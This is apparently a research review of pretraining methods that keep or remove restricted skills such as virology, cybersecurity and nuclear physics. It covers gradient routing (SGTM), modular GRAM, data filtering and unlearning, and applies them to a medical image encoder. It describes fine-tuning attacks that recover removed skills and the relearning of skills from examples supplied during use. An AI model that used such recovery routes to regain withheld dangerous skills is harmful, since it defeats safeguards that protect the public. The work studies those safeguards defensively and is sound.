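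SGTM's removal of biology knowledge withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The team fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched the unfiltered model's. This took 13 million biology tokens for the model treated with RMU, 85 million for the weakly filtered model, and 92 million for both the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model. The SGTM model's small advantage over the weakly filtered one may partly reflect its slightly worse general ability. When the researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model that had been trained less and had the same general ability, the two models were indistinguishable late in the fine-tuning.

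SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. In a separate test, the team trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the number left unlabeled.

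The likely reason is that labeled text first makes the reserved weights good at Spanish. Unlabeled Spanish text then produces its largest relative changes in those weights, so most of what the model learns from it ends up there. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues confirmed the pattern by measuring how strongly each kind of text changed each group of weights. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as models grew, though the largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

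### GRAM: one module for each skill

A developer may want to give virologists a model that has virology and everyone else a model that doesn't. With filtering, this means training two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a method that needs only one training run, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds several small modules to each layer of the network, one for each restricted skill. The output of the layer is

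*h*ₒᵤₜ = *m*₁ *E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₂ *E*₂(*h*ᵢₙ) + … + *m*_N *E*_N(*h*ᵢₙ),

where *h*ᵢₙ is the layer's input, *E*₁ is a large general block, and *E*₂ to *E*_N are the small modules. Each *m* is a switch set to 1 or 0. The general block is always on, so *m*₁ = 1. To remove virology, the developer sets the virology module's switch to 0 or deletes the module.

The training rules decide what each module learns. In the main test they were:

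- **General text** always trains the general weights, which include the general block and everything else the modules share. In a fifth of the batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the network works whether modules are on or off.
- **Virology text** runs through the general weights and the virology module. The module learns from every batch, and the general weights learn from about half of them. The other modules stay off and unchanged.

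Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio. They first fit a curve *L*(*s*) to an ordinary model's loss after *s* training steps. Then

compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(loss of the new model) / *L*⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model).

A ratio of 0.6 means the new model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio would be 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and 0 for all others.

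Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that a model is missing 40% of a skill. If loss fell in proportion to *s*^−0.1, for example, a model with a ratio of 0.6 would have a loss only 5% higher than the fully trained one.

The team first tested GRAM on a collection of children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which served as the restricted skills. They compared it with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible. DEMix, an earlier modular design, gives each subject its own block and has no large shared block.

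| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM almost exactly reproduced the effect of filtering, while fine-tuning nearly undid MaxEnt. But the filtered models still scored 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires ordinary English. Filtering can't remove the part of a skill that a model learns from the remaining text. DEMix avoids shared weights more strictly, so each block had to learn basic English from its own small share of the text, and the model did badly at everything.

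Another experiment on the stories measured this trade-off directly. Roland's team varied how often the general weights learned from text on the restricted topics:

| General weights learn from restricted text | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

More sharing improved the skills the developer wanted, including general ones, but also left more of the unwanted skill in the model. The developer therefore has to choose how much sharing to allow.

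### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each subject has its own switch, so the developer can set up the model in 16 ways.

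GRAM matched models trained separately on filtered data, both on general text and on the subjects kept and removed. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five versions compared, so GRAM took a fifth as much training. An alternative that trained LoRA adapters on top of a filtered model did about as well as GRAM when one adapter was on. It generally got worse with several on at once, while GRAM didn't.

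To test recovery, the team fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences from a removed subject, about half a million tokens, and kept the best result from up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt had suppressed the subjects well at first, but fine-tuning mostly reversed this. The attack was much weaker than the one O'Brien's team used. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or compute to recover part of a removed skill even from a filtered model.

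They then repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. Larger models lost more of the removed subjects while keeping general text and virology. The team thinks small models mostly learn how language works in general, which helps with every subject, while larger ones learn more facts that only the restricted text contains and so lose more when those subjects are removed.

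Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but partly because the attacker in the test had 512 sequences at every model size while the training data grew about a hundredfold. Those sequences equaled about a fifth of the restricted text for each subject at the smallest size and about 0.2% at the largest.

GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when labels were missing. In a test on a model with 400 million parameters, the team removed the labels from half the training text. Filtering treated unlabeled text as general, so the filtered model trained on half of the forbidden material. It reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, where lower means better removal. GRAM let all the weights learn from unlabeled text and still reached 0.60 with its modules switched off. Its general ability was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The team attributes GRAM's better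 removal to absorption, as in SGTM, but hasn't tested this directly.

Unlike access control by a secret marker, GRAM would let a developer delete a module and publish the rest of the weights. GRAM is still only a research method. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a restricted skill from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. The subjects they tested were fairly distinct. Lisp is probably the closest to the polyp case, because the general text included plenty of other programming languages, and much of what a model learns about one language helps with another.

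### What to leave out of an image model

All the experiments above used text. There are also small experiments on images, because researchers who study unlearning often retrain a network without one class to get a fair comparison. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, a digit classifier that never trained on one of the digits could recognize it after researchers refitted the classifier's last layer.

A polyp-detection model that has never trained on images of soldiers might be easy to adapt in the same way. Filtering the training data would prevent the model from having a hidden skill at finding soldiers, but it could still have features that help an attacker teach it that skill.

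Explicitly military material, including the camouflaged soldiers in the CAMO dataset, is the easiest to leave out. Removing it would have almost no effect on the model's medical skills. It would probably prevent the model from learning to tell types of tank apart, because few other pictures show how they differ. It would do little to stop the model from detecting camouflaged objects, since Lei and colleagues' model found them fairly well without training on any labeled examples.

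A stricter developer could drop every photograph that contains a person or a vehicle. Existing detectors could find most of these with little compute, but they would tend to miss well-hidden people, and those pictures matter most. The filter would also have to reject a street scene because of one parked car, much as a document filter rejects a whole medical paper because of two terms. The remaining pictures would still include animals in grass, fruit among leaves and other objects that blend into their surroundings.

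The developer could also train on medical images alone. This requires no classifier, and the model would learn nothing specific to people or vehicles. However, a hospital with little data could end up with a worse model, because some of Matsoukas and colleagues' medical models did much worse without ImageNet features. Even a model trained only on medical images would learn to detect faint boundaries, because polyps have them.

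Confinement might avoid some of these drawbacks, because the network would still train on ordinary photographs. Many image encoders are transformers, so a developer could add GRAM's modules to their layers with little change. One module would hold what the encoder learned from pictures of people and vehicles, and the developer would delete that module before giving the encoder to hospitals.

It is hard to decide what belongs in the module. An encoder trained on a photograph of a person in a forest learns about edges, shadows and texture as well as people. If the general weights learn from such pictures, they will pick up features that help with targeting, but withholding the pictures may cost hospitals features they need. The restricted subjects made up about 1% of the text in GRAM's main test and 3.7% in SGTM's Wikipedia test, while people and vehicles appear in a much larger share of ordinary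 photographs. The colonoscopy frames would also train the general weights to find objects that blend into their background. Deleting the module would then remove what is specific to people and vehicles but leave that shared ability.

Leaving a skill out of training may also fail if the model can learn from examples during use. Even if Spider's developer had left all pictures of soldiers out of its training, users could supply their own as examples. Similarly, filtered language models could answer questions once they were given the right abstract.

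A vision version of the GRAM experiment could measure how much of this matters. Researchers would train one encoder on everything, one without people and vehicles, and one with a removable module for them. They would also vary how often the restricted pictures update the general weights. After deleting the module, they would fine-tune all three encoders on the same small sets of polyp and camouflaged-soldier images. If fewer updates from the restricted pictures made soldiers much harder to find while polyps with faint edges stayed easy, much of the targeting skill would be specific enough to remove. If both became harder to find, the two tasks would depend on the same features, and moving those features into the module would also take them away from the hospital.
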